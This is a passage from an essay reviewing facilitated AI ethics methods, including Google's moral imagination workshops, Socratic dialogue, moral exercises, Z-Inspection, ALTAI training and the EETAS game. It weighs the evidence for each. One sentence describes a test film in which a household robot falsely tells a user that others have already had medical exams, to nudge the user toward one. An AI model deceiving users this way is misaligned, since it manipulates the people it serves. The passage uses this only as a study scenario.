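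Patricia Werhane brought moral imagination into business ethics in the 1990s. She thought that people in organisations do wrong more often because their picture of a situation is too narrow than because they knowingly break a rule. That picture determines what they count as the problem, whom they notice and which options look feasible. A team building the benefit agency's fraud detector might see its task as catching more fraud with the same number of investigators. Someone with more moral imagination might ask how many of the suspicious claims come from honest people who filled in a form wrongly. If most do, the agency could rewrite the form, an option the team would not have found by adjusting the detector's threshold.

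Lange and colleagues combine the two ideas. They define moral imagination as the ability to notice that one's view of a decision is limited, and to imagine other perspectives that reveal new options or considerations. They argue that ethical questions rarely come up in routine engineering work, so a facilitator has to interrupt that work to raise them. Their larger aim is to change what engineers consider part of their job.

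### From sign-up to project plan

*Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the workshop runs. A team lead, a product manager or another team member usually requests it. Participation is voluntary because the organisers expect people to resist ethics sessions imposed on them.

The facilitators then hold an intake meeting with whoever made the request. They learn what the team is building, what it wants from the day and how its members get on, and they check that the interest is real. They also have to show that they understand the technology. They use what they learn to write a technomoral scenario, a short story that places the team's technology in a future where its ethical problems become visible. In the 2023 description, the story carried the logic of the technology five or ten years forward and ended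 on a cliffhanger.

The workshop takes one or two days and has three phases. The first, Reflect, uses exercises to bring out what participants already assume about their technology and their responsibilities. The facilitators present the scenario and assign roles, such as users, regulators, an affected community or someone who wants to misuse the product. Participants then describe how the technology looks to someone in their assigned role.

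In the Articulate phase, participants step out of their roles and deliberate as a group. The facilitators ask which values are at stake, whose interests the technology affects, what responsibilities the team has and what it is uncertain about. Participants discuss how much each consideration matters and where considerations conflict. When someone has an intuition but no words for it, a facilitator may offer a term such as autonomy or dignity.

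The Action phase turns the discussion into Responsibility Objectives, which are specific commitments to investigate something, change a design or add a review. The team writes them into documents it already uses to run the project, such as its product requirements or its list of objectives and the results that will measure them. The fraud detector's team might commit to measuring how often the system wrongly flags seasonal workers before the next release, and name the person who will do it. "Treat claimants fairly" would not qualify because it restates the principle without specifying what the team will do.

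The earlier version of the workshop had four steps and gave more room to argument. Facilitators outlined moral theories as tools for looking at a problem from different angles. Participants responded to arguments and tried to agree on how to resolve a particular value conflict. They also did an exercise based on Rawls's "veil of ignorance", which asks people to judge an arrangement without knowing which position in it they will occupy. Facilitators later concluded that philosophical vocabulary was alienating engineers and switched to plain language, which probably made the sessions easier to follow. The three-phase protocol, as Lange and colleagues describe it, has no separate step for testing reasons, so a reader persuaded by the first view would want to know whether that testing survived the change.

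### A worked scenario: Intentional Rain

*Moral Imagination for Engineering Teams* (Keeling, Lange and colleagues, 2024) includes a complete scenario with instructions for running it. The scenario is set in 2034, when a Dublin company called Intentional Rain Research can steer rain clouds by manipulating air pressure around the globe, guided by machine learning models of the atmosphere. World leaders celebrate when the company, backed by the United Nations, sends rain to Dryland, where drought and wildfires have displaced thousands of people and devastated farming.

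Six weeks later, the downpours have washed away topsoil in Dryland and lowered its yields, while an area to the southeast gets far less rain than before. In neighbouring Beeland, the honeybee population has collapsed and the harvest has suffered. Beeland's farmers demand an immediate stop, and its president declares that the country does not consent. The company struggles to explain any of this because it has linked two complex systems, the weather and its own model.

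A facilitator reads the story aloud without judging anyone in it. Participants then play Beeland farmers, environmental activists, journalists, the company's engineers or a United Nations spokesperson. Each group prepares an opening statement and questions for the others, and the facilitator chairs a mock public hearing. A participant playing a journalist might ask whom the company consulted before it launched, and a colleague playing one of its engineers has to answer. After the hearing, the participants discuss which moments stood out and what mattered most to each party. They also discuss where the parties' interests conflict, what each party should do now, and whether any of them is obliged to do it.

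Keeling and colleagues add notes on the points the discussion should have reached. The people of Dryland and Beeland had no part in designing a technology that changed their lives, which makes its legitimacy doubtful. The company intervened in a system too complex for it to predict, so it might have started small and expanded only as evidence came in. It also gained power over farmers' livelihoods, and another way of deploying the technology might have left them less dependent on it. Engineers building a fraud detector, a recommendation system or a medical chatbot could ask the same questions about their own launch. The fictional technology gives them some distance from their work, whereas a Socratic dialogue starts from a participant's own experience.

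Much also depends on who writes the scenario. This one has no role for Dryland's farmers, who have gained rain and lost soil and may well want the project to continue. The activists can mention Dryland's climate, but a group could finish the hearing without anyone arguing for the people the company set out to help. Keeling and colleagues acknowledge that different combinations of roles make different considerations look important. Two facilitators could therefore lead the same team to different judgements just by choosing different roles.

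Role-play has another weakness, which follows from Habermas's argument for real discussion. An engineer who plays a Beeland farmer can draw only on what they imagine about farming. Keeling and colleagues partly accept this, since one stated aim of the exercise is to show participants the value of seeking information from many kinds of stakeholders. The hearing can therefore help participants work out whom to ask, but it is not a record of what those people think.

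There is better evidence that tailored stories get engineers' attention. Nahar and colleagues used a language model to write short accounts of harm that a practitioner's own system might cause, and designed them to be concrete, severe and surprising. In one, software that schedules lift maintenance keeps postponing repairs to the accessible lift because few people use it, until it breaks down with a disabled employee inside. In a study of 29 practitioners, most of whom had no special interest in responsible AI, those who saw such stories spent about ten times as long identifying harms as those who saw plainer ones, and added about five times as many new categories of harm. Nahar and colleagues counted harms and coded how deeply people reflected on them, but did not test whether the extra harms were likely or whether anyone changed a system as a result.

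### The study of more than 70 workshops

Between 2019 and 2025 the Google team ran more than 70 workshops for about 1,000 participants, a large number for the field. The 26 workshop studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed had an average of 12 participants. Lange and colleagues (2026) set out to explain why engineers take some ethics sessions seriously and dismiss others.

The team used the workshops' agendas, scenarios, worksheets and draft objectives, along with facilitators' notes and debriefs about what went well and badly. The lead researcher, Benjamin Lange, also observed ten workshops without taking part, and interviewed facilitators and some participants. The team studied a varied and well-documented set of workshops closely, then scanned the others to see whether the same patterns recurred and to look for exceptions.

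In the close study, the researchers analysed "critical incidents", distinct episodes in which participants took up an ethical question seriously, stalled, called the exercise irrelevant, or passed responsibility to someone else. They coded the incidents, compared them with one another and grouped them into 24 types of failure. They revised a definition when an incident did not fit it, and discussed the results with the facilitators.

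They argue that a loss of epistemic trust links these failures. Epistemic trust, as they define it, is the degree to which practitioners consider a workshop, its facilitators and its content worth taking seriously. In their model, good design creates this trust, trust leads people to engage, and engagement improves both the reasoning during the workshop and what the team does afterwards. They divide epistemic trust into five dimensions.

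| Dimension | What participants need to find | A typical failure | A suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The ethical content bears on their work | Talk about fairness never reaches a design decision | Build the scenario and examples from the team's own project |
| Inclusivity | Anyone can speak and disagree | Senior people dominate, or the group agrees too fast | Collect written answers first and invite dissent |
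| Agency | They are the ones deliberating | They wait to be taught, or say the matter belongs to the lawyers | Facilitators talk less and return to what the team controls |
| Authority | The facilitators are credible | A facilitator gets a technical fact wrong | Pair facilitators whose expertise differs, and admit the mistake |
| Alignment | Ethical reflection supports their work | Conclusions never reach the project plan | Write commitments into existing planning documents |

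Sixteen of the failures each fall under one dimension other than Alignment, four fall under Alignment, and four arise where two dimensions conflict. For example, facilitators with strong technical backgrounds gain authority easily but may accept an engineer's framing of a problem without question. The study derives nine design principles from these findings. Besides the responses in the table, facilitators should explain why they use role-play, agree on goals openly with the team, and challenge assumptions in a way that invites challenge in return.

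Interviewees said that tailoring the scenario influenced a workshop's success more than any other factor. In one session, a product team in the middle of a major technical change saw the planned exercises as a rigid checklist. The facilitators stopped and asked which technical challenge worried the team most. The answer exposed a conflict the team had been avoiding between scaling the system up and keeping it fair, and the group spent the rest of the session discussing it.

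### Agreement, rank and responsibility

Premature consensus is one of the failures that would damage the judgement itself as well as the mood of the discussion. A team settles on a shared view before anyone has explored the disagreement, perhaps because time is short or dissent is socially risky. Facilitators noticed that teams that worked well together sometimes deliberated less thoroughly. Yet follow-up interviews suggested that the teams whose members felt most comfortable speaking developed the most elaborate ethical frameworks. Both could be true if getting on with colleagues is different from feeling free to contradict them. The remedies are to ask directly for disagreement and to appoint a devil's advocate.

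Hierarchy can also produce an apparent consensus. In a workshop about how a team made its decisions, a senior manager took over the conversation early. He presented the project's ethical considerations as justifications for what the team had already decided, and spoke mainly to the facilitators. Junior members stayed largely silent. During time meant for individual reflection, he posted his thoughts in the shared chat. For the next exercise, the facilitators had people write down their answers before anyone spoke. They asked junior members by name for their views, and gently redirected the manager when he began to speak for others. By the afternoon, junior engineers were raising concerns that challenged what he had said.

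If the facilitators had recorded the team's judgement at noon, they would have recorded the manager's. The episode is good evidence that the order in which people speak can change what a group appears to think. It is weaker evidence for the particular remedy, because calling on quiet participants in other workshops produced reluctant, minimal answers. Lange and colleagues also do not report what the team decided or whether the junior engineers' concerns were sound.

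Participants at Google readily discussed an ethical problem but then assigned it elsewhere, with remarks such as "that's a policy decision" or "legal would need to weigh in". Lee and colleagues had encountered the same problem of deflected responsibility in the university laboratory. Facilitators respond by asking what the team itself can influence, which is sensible when the team is avoiding a choice that it will make anyway. But the division of labour that Gogoll and colleagues describe implies that some deflection is correct. An engineer who says that management should decide whether to sell a product to the police may be describing the company accurately, and researchers who code the remark as a failure of agency could miss that.

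The facilitators recommend groups of 8 to 16 people. In larger teams, particularly those with 20 or more, participation could be poorer and commitments more superficial, and some members felt that others had imposed the workshop on them. These observations come from the facilitators' debriefs, so they are closer to professional advice than to a measured effect.

### Which results lasted

If a robust judgement is one that survives the return to work, the most important failure is isolation from practice. Teams that had written Responsibility Objectives into their planning documents showed signs of still discussing them at follow-up, while workshops that ended in general discussion typically left little trace. Lange and colleagues treat the form of the output as a main determinant of lasting impact. The teams' commitment could also explain the pattern, since a team that cares about the issue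 is more likely both to write the objective down and to keep talking about it.

One episode complicates this advice. Soon after a workshop, a corporate restructuring changed the scope of the team's project, and the team eventually shelved its objectives because they no longer fitted. Objectives tied closely to a plan therefore seem likely to be dropped when the plan changes. The facilitators had also encouraged the team to produce a presentation for the whole company and an internal website, and both survived the restructuring. The presentation interested neighbouring teams, and the website kept discussion of the ethical issues going.

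These observations are about attention. Lange and colleagues followed up only where they could, and they have no systematic data on whether teams carried out their objectives. The workshop may well pass the practical test of robustness in some teams, but nobody knows how many.

### Engagement and good judgement

All the teams in the study had volunteered, and Lange and colleagues stress that they know nothing about the teams that stayed away. The volunteers' failures therefore arose under favourable conditions, among people who were probably more open to ethics than the average engineer. The programme is least likely to reach the data scientists who skipped the fairness section of a template. Making the workshop compulsory would reach them, but the organisers think it works because attendance is voluntary.

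The researchers were also studying their own programme. All of them worked at Google or Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, during at least part of the research, and three hold shares in the parent company. They acknowledge that facilitators have a stake in the programme's success, and say they cannot rule out self-serving bias. They call the failure types and design principles "practitioner hypotheses", and have not tested whether any principle prevents the failure it is meant to address. In 2023 the group wrote that it was studying the method's effectiveness separately. The 2026 study still has no formal measure of outcomes and no comparison with teams that did something else.

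This is not limited to Google. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) describes a training framework that its developers piloted with groups including 15 AI researchers and engineers in Serbia and 18 policymakers in China. The developers observed how participants handled the exercises but did not measure what they learned. *Ethics Training Agents* (2026) reports that participants' ethical sensitivity scores rose over the course of group role-play and discussion involving both people and AI agents. The effect sizes were 1.43 for awareness of ethical issues and 1.28 for reasoning about them, both large by the usual conventions. However, people who notice more ethical issues may still make bad decisions about them.

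That gap matters most for the model of epistemic trust, in which design builds trust, trust encourages engagement, and engagement leads to better ethical outcomes. The data cover only the earlier links. A group may trust its facilitators, talk freely and write down three objectives, but still choose the wrong ones. To judge the objectives, researchers would need a standard from outside the workshop. For example, they could ask people affected by the product to assess them, or give similar teams the same design problem with and without a workshop and have independent reviewers compare the results without knowing which teams had taken part in one.

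Another difficulty is that a workshop fails on the Alignment dimension when participants see ethics as opposed to their objectives, even though it sometimes is. If the right conclusion is that a team should not build its product, a facilitator who says so may lose the participants' support, while one who helps them build it more considerately may keep their trust. The workshop that reached the worse judgement would then score higher on engagement.

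### Judging one's employer

The most common objection to leaving interpretation with builders is that employees will not judge against the company that pays them. Rawls's conditions would exclude many of their verdicts for this reason. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a survey of software practitioners, found that 25% did not feel empowered to intervene when they noticed an ethical problem in their employer's software, and that 19% were unsure whether more senior colleagues would consider their concerns.

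Lange and colleagues discuss a subtler version of the problem, which they call co-optation. A company can host ethical discussions and benefit from being seen to do so without changing its plans. The public forums that some AI companies sponsor attract similar suspicion. Lange and colleagues' method builds trust partly by aligning ethics with engineering goals, and they admit that this trust can legitimise those goals.

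They reply that several features of the workshop counter this. Teams choose to take part, so the session does not begin as a compliance formality. Facilitators ask questions and leave the judgements to participants, which makes it harder for a team to treat ethics as the facilitator's responsibility. Facilitators are also supposed to challenge assumptions, including whether the team is solving the right problem and whether it should drop some of its aims. They make room for critical views that senior people might prefer not to hear, as they did with the manager who spoke first.

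These features probably help against deference within a team. They do less to counter the influence of the employer's interests, as Lange and colleagues mostly concede. The facilitators work for the same company as the participants. Turning a moral concern into a Responsibility Objective can reduce it to something that fits the existing plan. And no workshop can settle a company-wide conflict between commercial pressure and social values. They therefore claim only that trust within teams is necessary for responsible innovation, not that it is sufficient. Even that claim goes beyond their evidence, because regulation might change what a team builds whether or not its members trust anyone. None of the five episodes they recount in detail ends with a team abandoning a project.

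Recent events at Google DeepMind show that the objection is too sweeping as a claim about individuals. Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that the research engineer Sofia Liguori had left over the company's military work. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner describes opposing Google's AI deal with the Pentagon from inside, appealing to senior figures, and leaving after the company signed it. Both judged against their employer and gave up their jobs. But neither had the authority to decide the matter, and the people who did were not obliged to deliberate with them.

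Decisions about the contracts also belong to a level that Gogoll and colleagues place above the development team. In another of their examples, a company asks engineers to keep birds off a property. The engineers can weigh spikes against loud noises or a trained falcon, but Gogoll and colleagues do not think the engineers should decide whether restricting the birds' movements is permissible at all. They add that an engineer who suspects her superiors have overlooked a serious ethical issue has a duty to check. Checking achieves nothing if the superiors have already considered the issue and decided against her.

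Some employees want more than to be consulted. Steinhorn (2026) reported in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* on December 1 that Google DeepMind's London staff would soon vote on forming a union to represent about 1,200 people. Its organisers want the right to refuse work on ethical grounds, especially on technology that would let armed forces automate killing without restriction. A Responsibility Objective binds a team only as long as its managers keep it in the plan. A right of refusal would let employees act on their judgement even when managers disagreed, though that judgement would still come from the people who build the system rather than the people it is used on.

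## Other facilitated methods for professionals

Google's moral imagination workshop starts from a fictional story. Other methods start from a product under development, an official list of requirements, or something that happened to a participant, and they differ over whether the group has to agree. The people who developed these methods usually claim both that participants get better at ethical reasoning and that the group reaches conclusions worth acting on, but evidence for the first claim does not support the second.

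### Socratic dialogue

In a Socratic dialogue, a group examines one real experience and looks for the principle behind each person's judgement of it. Leonard Nelson and Gustav Heckmann, who developed the modern version in the twentieth century, wanted participants to reach a reasoned consensus. Later practitioners, including Jos Kessels, treat disagreement as something to learn from rather than eliminate.

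*The Socratic Dialogue as a Method for Virtue Ethics in AI* (Wilders, Martínez de Rituerto de Troya and Dobbe) describes a session at a Dutch bank that followed Kessels's version of the Socratic dialogue. The seven participants worked on software that monitors transactions for fraud and terrorist financing. Four were data scientists, two were legal specialists and one was an expert in compliance and ethics. A paid facilitator from outside the bank led them for about two and a half hours.

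The group first agreed on a question that neither facts nor legislation could answer: "To what extent do we want a machine to track down crime?" Each participant then described a time when they had been unsure what to do, and the group voted to examine a legal specialist's experience. The specialist had once taken a call from a customer whose account the bank had frozen. The customer had an Arabic surname and had donated to an Islamic foundation. Procedure required the specialist to tell her that the freeze was related to terrorism and transfer the call at once. The specialist found her explanation plausible and consulted a manager, but the instruction stood. The customer turned out to have done nothing wrong.

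The others questioned their colleague, first about the facts and then about motives and feelings, until they found the moment of greatest moral discomfort. The facilitator interrupted anyone who gave advice or asked a leading question. Participants then imagined themselves in that moment and said what they would feel, think and do. One data scientist would have sympathised with the customer but accepted the need to investigate. Another would have lost confidence in the system and wanted to know how often it was wrong.

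The group then moved from these reactions to general rules. A data scientist suggested using machines only when there is certainty and leaving doubtful cases to people. A legal specialist replied that a machine may be certain only because it has processed too little data. The specialist accepted automation for a first stage, but wanted someone who understood the whole process to decide whether to report a customer. The objection about certainty works like a counterexample in reflective equilibrium, because it exposes an assumption in the proposed rule. Unlike reflective equilibrium, the method does not require anyone to revise the rule or withdraw the objection. In the last phase, the group looked for the value underlying the whole discussion and arrived at the duty to protect human dignity.

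The recorded judgement consists of 24 short maxims, some of which conflict. According to one, empathy is important in assessing criminality, but according to another it should play a part only when the machine is uncertain. The researchers worded the maxims themselves from a note-taker's minutes.

Wilders and colleagues conclude that the dialogue cultivated practical wisdom and the courage to voice concerns. They infer this from what people said in a single session, without testing anyone before or after it, so the study shows participants using these skills but cannot show that the dialogue developed them. There is even less evidence about the participants' conclusions. Their maxims contain arguments both for and against letting bank staff override the system, and Wilders and colleagues report no change in procedure. The method seems best suited to finding out what a team disagrees about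 before someone else decides.

### Moral exercises

The EU's AI Act calls for people who oversee certain AI systems to have the necessary skills, training and authority. In *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems*, Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025) argue that these overseers also need moral judgement, which takes practice. Their moral exercises borrow from early monastic communities, which made decisions together through attentive listening.

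Participants hear about a particular AI system, then write alone, noting the risks they see and choosing the most critical. They do the same with recommendations. The worksheet limits each answer to 500 to 800 characters. They then sit in a circle and read out their answers without explaining them, while the others copy them down as faithfully as they can. Each person picks a recommendation that someone else made. Finally, small groups discuss the collected recommendations, choose the two with the most agreement, and write a third, which may combine several or keep an unusual idea that might otherwise be lost. Counting the overlaps between groups gives a ranked list.

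Crafa and Scantamburlo ran three pilots in the second half of 2024. The longest took four hours and involved 13 employees of a digital services company in Milan, who examined a virtual assistant that the company was building to answer staff questions using internal documents. The other two were about AI tutors and took 90 minutes each. One involved 20 academics and professionals at an AI ethics workshop, and the other involved 15 students at a German university.

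The Milan employees worried that the assistant would draw on outdated files and that colleagues would talk to each other less. One suggested putting the effort into better data instead of a powerful assistant. There was strong support for a multidisciplinary committee to monitor quality, although people meant different things by quality.

Only this group completed a questionnaire. Their average ratings on a five-point scale were 4.8 for how comfortable they felt and 4.2 for how much the exercise stimulated ethical reflection. All fully agreed that practising their moral abilities was useful in their profession. These scores show that participants liked the session, which its designers moderated themselves. Crafa and Scantamburlo did not test whether anyone became better at overseeing AI, and they acknowledge that such effects are hard to measure.

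The evidence about conclusions is slightly better than for the Socratic dialogue, because the company used a report of the outcomes when it continued developing the assistant, though Crafa and Scantamburlo do not say what it changed. Some participants asked what ensured that their recommendations were morally correct. Crafa and Scantamburlo answer that moral decisions can hardly be sorted into correct and incorrect, but that one can assess the quality of the process that led to them. This is a reasonable defence of the exercise as training, but a company deciding whether to follow a recommendation would still want to know if it was a good one.

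Both 90-minute pilots left out the small-group discussion. Participants heard each other's proposals but had no set opportunity to question them, so the sessions were closer to a survey than to deliberation. Even so, one student remarked that they would have put sustainability first if working alone, whereas the group settled on shared concerns such as data privacy. Counting what people have in common tends to favour shared concerns, whether or not they are the most serious. Some people at the AI ethics workshop feared that marginal views would disappear in this way. Crafa and Scantamburlo think the discussion they had to omit would have helped, since groups would have been asked to look for isolated views worth keeping.

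### Z-Inspection

A group judging a specific AI system may need knowledge that its members lack. The computer scientists who started Z-Inspection discovered this when they tried to apply the EU's ethics guidelines to a real system. They could assess its technical properties but not its medical ones, and they struggled to identify ethical dilemmas. They recruited specialists from other fields and designed a process that draws on their expertise. *Lessons Learned from Assessing Trustworthy AI in Practice* (Vetter, Amann and colleagues, 2023) describes this process in three phases.

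In the set-up phase, the team establishes who asked for the assessment, what will happen to the results, whether anyone has a conflict of interest and which parts of the system to examine. Vetter and colleagues recommend 10 to 20 members, including engineers, lawyers, ethicists, users and specialists in the field where the system operates. The experts are unpaid volunteers.

The assessment phase begins with socio-technical scenarios, which describe who will use the system, in what setting and with what expectations. The system's owners must support their claims about it with evidence. Experts divide into working groups by discipline, and each group lists problems in its own words before seeing the other groups' lists. A catalogue of common tensions, such as the one between accuracy and fairness, helps experts without a background in ethics. Each group then maps its problems to the EU guidelines'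 seven requirements, which include transparency, and representatives of the groups agree on one list.

In the last phase, the team makes recommendations based on the kind of conflict it has found. In a true dilemma, the owners cannot satisfy both values, so they should choose openly and explain their choice. With a dilemma in practice, better data or technology might resolve the conflict. In a false dilemma, a third option satisfies both values. The benefit agency's fraud detector could involve all three. The conflict between equal error rates and equally reliable flags is a true dilemma as long as fraud rates differ. The many wrong flags among seasonal workers may be a dilemma in practice that better earnings data would ease. The choice between catching fraud and sparing honest people who misread a form is a false dilemma, because rewriting the form would serve both aims.

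This process takes much longer than an afternoon. *Lessons Learned in Performing a Trustworthy AI and Fundamental Rights Assessment* (van Vledder, Vetter and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Dutch pilot, run from May 2022 to January 2023, in which the team assessed software that maps heathland from satellite images. For *To explain or not to explain?*, Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022) held four online workshops, with 8 to 29 participants, on a system that detects cardiac arrest during emergency calls.

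In *Co-design for Trustworthy AI*, Beuthan, Coffee and colleagues (2026) assessed a tool from Seoul National University that shows which genes contribute most to a person's estimated risk of type 2 diabetes. Its designers hoped it would help doctors explain the risk to patients, but nobody had tested whether it did. The medical group found that the tool had no clearly defined role in treatment, and that an explanation could be technically correct but useless in a short consultation. Both the medical and technical groups warned about using it for people whose ancestry differed from that of the East Asian populations in its training data, and the technical group judged it not yet ready for clinical use.

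These findings are specific enough for a developer to check and act on, unlike the maxims or the ranked recommendations. The assessors were not entirely independent, since five of the 16 authors belong to the school that built the tool. Z-Inspection teams also depend on owners to supply information and follow the advice. Vetter and colleagues call getting owners to act "an open area of practical research", though they describe one disagreement between experts that led the developers of a skin cancer tool to refine its main goal.

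The mapping step is less reliable. In the most complex assessment, more than 40 experts found over 50 issues, and different groups assigned similar issues to very different EU requirements. Vetter and colleagues had to use language-processing software to find the overlaps. They regard the variety of mappings as a strength because each discipline brings out a different side of a problem. That is a good reason to include several disciplines in the team, but a finding of, say, poor transparency may partly reflect who did the mapping. The written description of an issue is probably more informative than the requirement assigned to it.

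### A philosopher's account of a heart-risk device

An early assessment organised by Roberto Zicari, one of the developers of Z-Inspection, looked at a device that analyses electrocardiograms for signs of coming heart disease. *What a Philosopher Learned at an AI Ethics Evaluation* (Brusseau, 2020) is a frank insider's account of the work. Between 8 and 12 people usually attended the online meetings, most of them northern Europeans.

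Trying the device was more useful to the team than reading about it. The device showed patients either a green or a red light, and seeing the colours made the team ask how patients might respond to them. Someone with a green result might stop worrying about their diet, and someone with a red one might give up activities they could safely have continued. A written description of the results as positive or negative had not raised these questions as forcefully.

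The discussions were less orderly than a flow chart of the process implies. When Brusseau explained Kant's idea of dignity through Kant's example of executing prisoners, the team lost an hour to an argument about capital punishment. He learned to drop philosophical points that would not affect any of the company's decisions. This kept the work moving, but it also let the company's likely options influence which arguments the team pursued.

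The team had trouble finishing because its members kept debating what counted as an ethical issue and how to classify it. Eventually, each member described every issue in a few words and assigned it to a principle, a requirement and a sub-requirement from the EU guidelines. This made their answers easy to compare, and they quickly reached agreement. Brusseau accepts that ethical nuances were lost, but he thinks the team would otherwise have reached no conclusion. He sees an evaluation as valuable mainly for the questions it raises for the company.

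### Training with the EU's assessment list

The EU also publishes the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a set of questions that organisations can use to assess their own systems. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, by Prégent and Grinbaum, presents a training framework built around ALTAI. In a three-hour session, groups of up to seven read a realistic case, use a checklist to find the most serious issues, and match them to ALTAI's requirements. They then choose practical measures from a long list and look for conflicts between the requirements.

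In one exercise, a driverless taxi collecting a patient from a hospital stops where it blocks an ambulance, and a remote operator takes two minutes to move it. Participants may propose at most eight measures, because people reviewing a project often want to adopt dozens and start to see trade-offs only when they have to leave some out. A group may also conclude that nobody should deploy the system, if it explains why no measure would be enough.

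Eleven pilot sessions involved 432 people, 250 of them engineering students at one event. The organisers did not measure learning, but they noticed that legal professionals tended to begin with privacy and discrimination, while many engineers began with technical robustness and safety. Policymakers and people from civil society often began with discrimination and well-being. Some groups agreed after comparing their reasons and others did not. Prégent and Grinbaum advise facilitators to accept either result.

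### EETAS, a game about trade-offs

EETAS (Ethical Trade-offs in Autonomous Systems) turns the same search for conflicts into a game. Menon, Carta and colleagues designed it so that developers of household robots could learn early how people want the robots to behave (*Improving Public Engagement with Ethical Complexities of Assistive Robots*). The game is intended for the public as well, but 93% of the players in the pilot had a background in design and 43% had one in robotics.

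Teams receive a plain description of a robot and a set of principles, such as obeying commands, keeping data private and protecting the user's safety. They first invent situations in which two principles conflict, such as a user asking the robot to help them get an alcoholic drink that could harm them. Pairs of teams then exchange situations. Each team decides what the robot should do and under what conditions the team would accept different behaviour, for instance if users had been warned in advance. A team earns one point for a situation that its partner team considers valid, two for agreeing on the robot's behaviour and three for finding workable conditions for an alternative. Teams can also use a block with sliding bars, each representing two competing principles.

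Under these rules, a team that remains divided for good reasons forfeits two points, which may lead to the premature consensus that facilitators at Google tried to prevent. The bars present every conflict as a trade-off between two principles, so they represent false dilemmas poorly.

Fewer than 20 people took part in the pilot. They rated their own understanding of ethical trade-offs in assistive robots from 0 to 5 before and after the workshop. The average rose from 2.6 to 3.8 among people without a robotics background and from 3.4 to 4.2 among those with one. There was no comparison group, and people may rate themselves higher after a workshop simply because they expect to have learned something. Teams used the sliding bars for 45% of the first phase but hardly touched them in the second, when they were deciding what the robot should do, so the toy seems to have helped people think of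 conflicts more than settle them.

Menon and colleagues also made a digital version for people who cannot or do not want to attend a workshop. Working alone, users watch five short films of a robot and set virtual sliders for each. In one film, the robot encourages someone to have a medical examination by falsely claiming that others have already had theirs. Fewer than 20 people without a background in robotics or design tried the digital version, taking 22 minutes on average, and 80% found it easy to use. The researchers hope to reach elderly and frail people this way, but they recruited through their own contacts and collected no personal information, so they cannot say whether any took part. Both studies examined how people experienced the tools, not whether the trade-offs they chose were well reasoned or would stay the same a week later.

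### Comparing the methods

| Method | Starting point | Who took part | Treatment of disagreement | Recorded output | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socratic dialogue | A case from a participant's own experience | 7 bank employees | Kept and explored | Maxims, some of them opposed | Very weak: one session and no outcome measure |
| Moral exercises | A scenario about a real or imagined AI system | 13 employees, 20 academics and professionals, 15 students | Everyone is heard, then groups look for agreement | Recommendations, ranked in the full version | Weak: satisfaction scores from one pilot, and one company used the results |
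| Z-Inspection | A real AI system, with scenarios of its use | Usually 10 to 20 experts, with the system's owners | Separate lists first, then consensus on one | Report on issues and tensions, with recommendations | Moderate for finding problems, weak for later effects: several published cases but no comparison |
| Training with the EU list | A scenario and a checklist | 432 people in 11 sessions | Allowed to remain if people give reasons | Up to eight measures, with reasons | Weak: informal observation only |
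| EETAS | Principles and a description of a robot | Fewer than 20 people, mostly designers | Points for agreeing | Situations and preferred behaviour | Weak: self-rated understanding before and after |

### Do checklists help people notice issues?

Z-Inspection and the training framework use the same EU requirements. Z-Inspection's working groups consult them after describing problems in their own words, whereas the trainees have a checklist from the start.

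Brusseau gives the strongest reason to worry about starting with a list, arguing that the principles a team adopts determine what can count as an ethical issue at all. His own example supports a weaker claim, that the principles affected how the team framed an issue more than whether anyone saw it. The team was concerned that a cheap heart test would lead to more follow-up tests and draw public money away from schools or parks. It first discussed this under the principle of doing good. After adopting a set of principles without that one, the team still had the concern but had to rebuild the discussion around justice.

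A list can also waste attention on irrelevant questions. Vetter and colleagues found that many of ALTAI's robustness questions concerned cyberattacks, although the devices they were assessing had no internet connection. The EU list is incomplete too, and the developers of Z-Inspection added two requirements, one about avoiding concentrations of power. They also point out that regulation may never settle whether AI is the right solution to a problem.

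People's attention is also narrow without a list. Prégent and Grinbaum introduced their list because people facing a complicated project often do not know where to begin, and because technical experts tend to fix on one technical problem and neglect the rest. In Brusseau's team, the requirement that no social group be left behind led members to ask whether the device would work equally well for patients of every race. Its training data came from a limited area, and the records did not always state race or gender. The doctors, starting from clinical experience, raised the problem of healthy people receiving a red light. By using both the list and clinical experience, the team found issues that either alone might have missed.

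People may think in terms of a checklist even when they aren't given one. Participants in Crafa and Scantamburlo's second pilot, at an AI ethics workshop, had no checklist but tended to write stock phrases such as "checking for bias" and "human in the loop". The Milan employees, who were discussing a tool they might have to use, wrote more personally about their hopes and fears. Familiarity with the standard vocabulary, or distance from the case, may narrow people's thinking as much as a checklist does.

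It therefore seems sensible to begin with the case and use a list later to check for omissions. *Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare* (2025) goes further and credits Z-Inspection with revealing tensions that "tick box compliance" would obscure, but none of these studies compared the two on the same system. The experiment by Nahar and colleagues comes closest, but it compared vivid stories of harm with plainer ones, without a checklist. A direct test would give similar teams the same system, with half receiving the list at the start and half only after writing down their own concerns. Reviewers who did not know when each team had received the list could then judge how many serious problems it had found.

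## The case for an informed and representative public

Engineering teams and expert panels can examine an AI system closely, but nobody chose them to represent the people it will affect. James Fishkin, Hélène Landemore and other democratic theorists hold that the judgement that should count is the one a cross-section of the public would reach if given good information and time for discussion. On this view, a judgement is robust if such a group still holds it after learning the relevant facts and hearing the arguments against it.

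Most people have had no reason to think about whether software should help decide parole, so an ordinary opinion survey on the subject mainly collects first reactions. Leaving the public out avoids this problem but hands the decision to people with interests of their own. *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, from a Stanford research centre, warns that technology companies competing for profit may overlook ethical problems that ordinary people would see. To address the weakness of surveys, Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford University, proposes giving a representative sample good conditions for thinking before asking for its opinion. In the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI*, he says that one such exercise revealed "the public's considered judgments".

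Rawls also relied on considered judgements, but he wanted judges who were already competent and impartial. Fishkin wants people who resemble the population, and relies on deliberation to inform them and expose them to opposing views.

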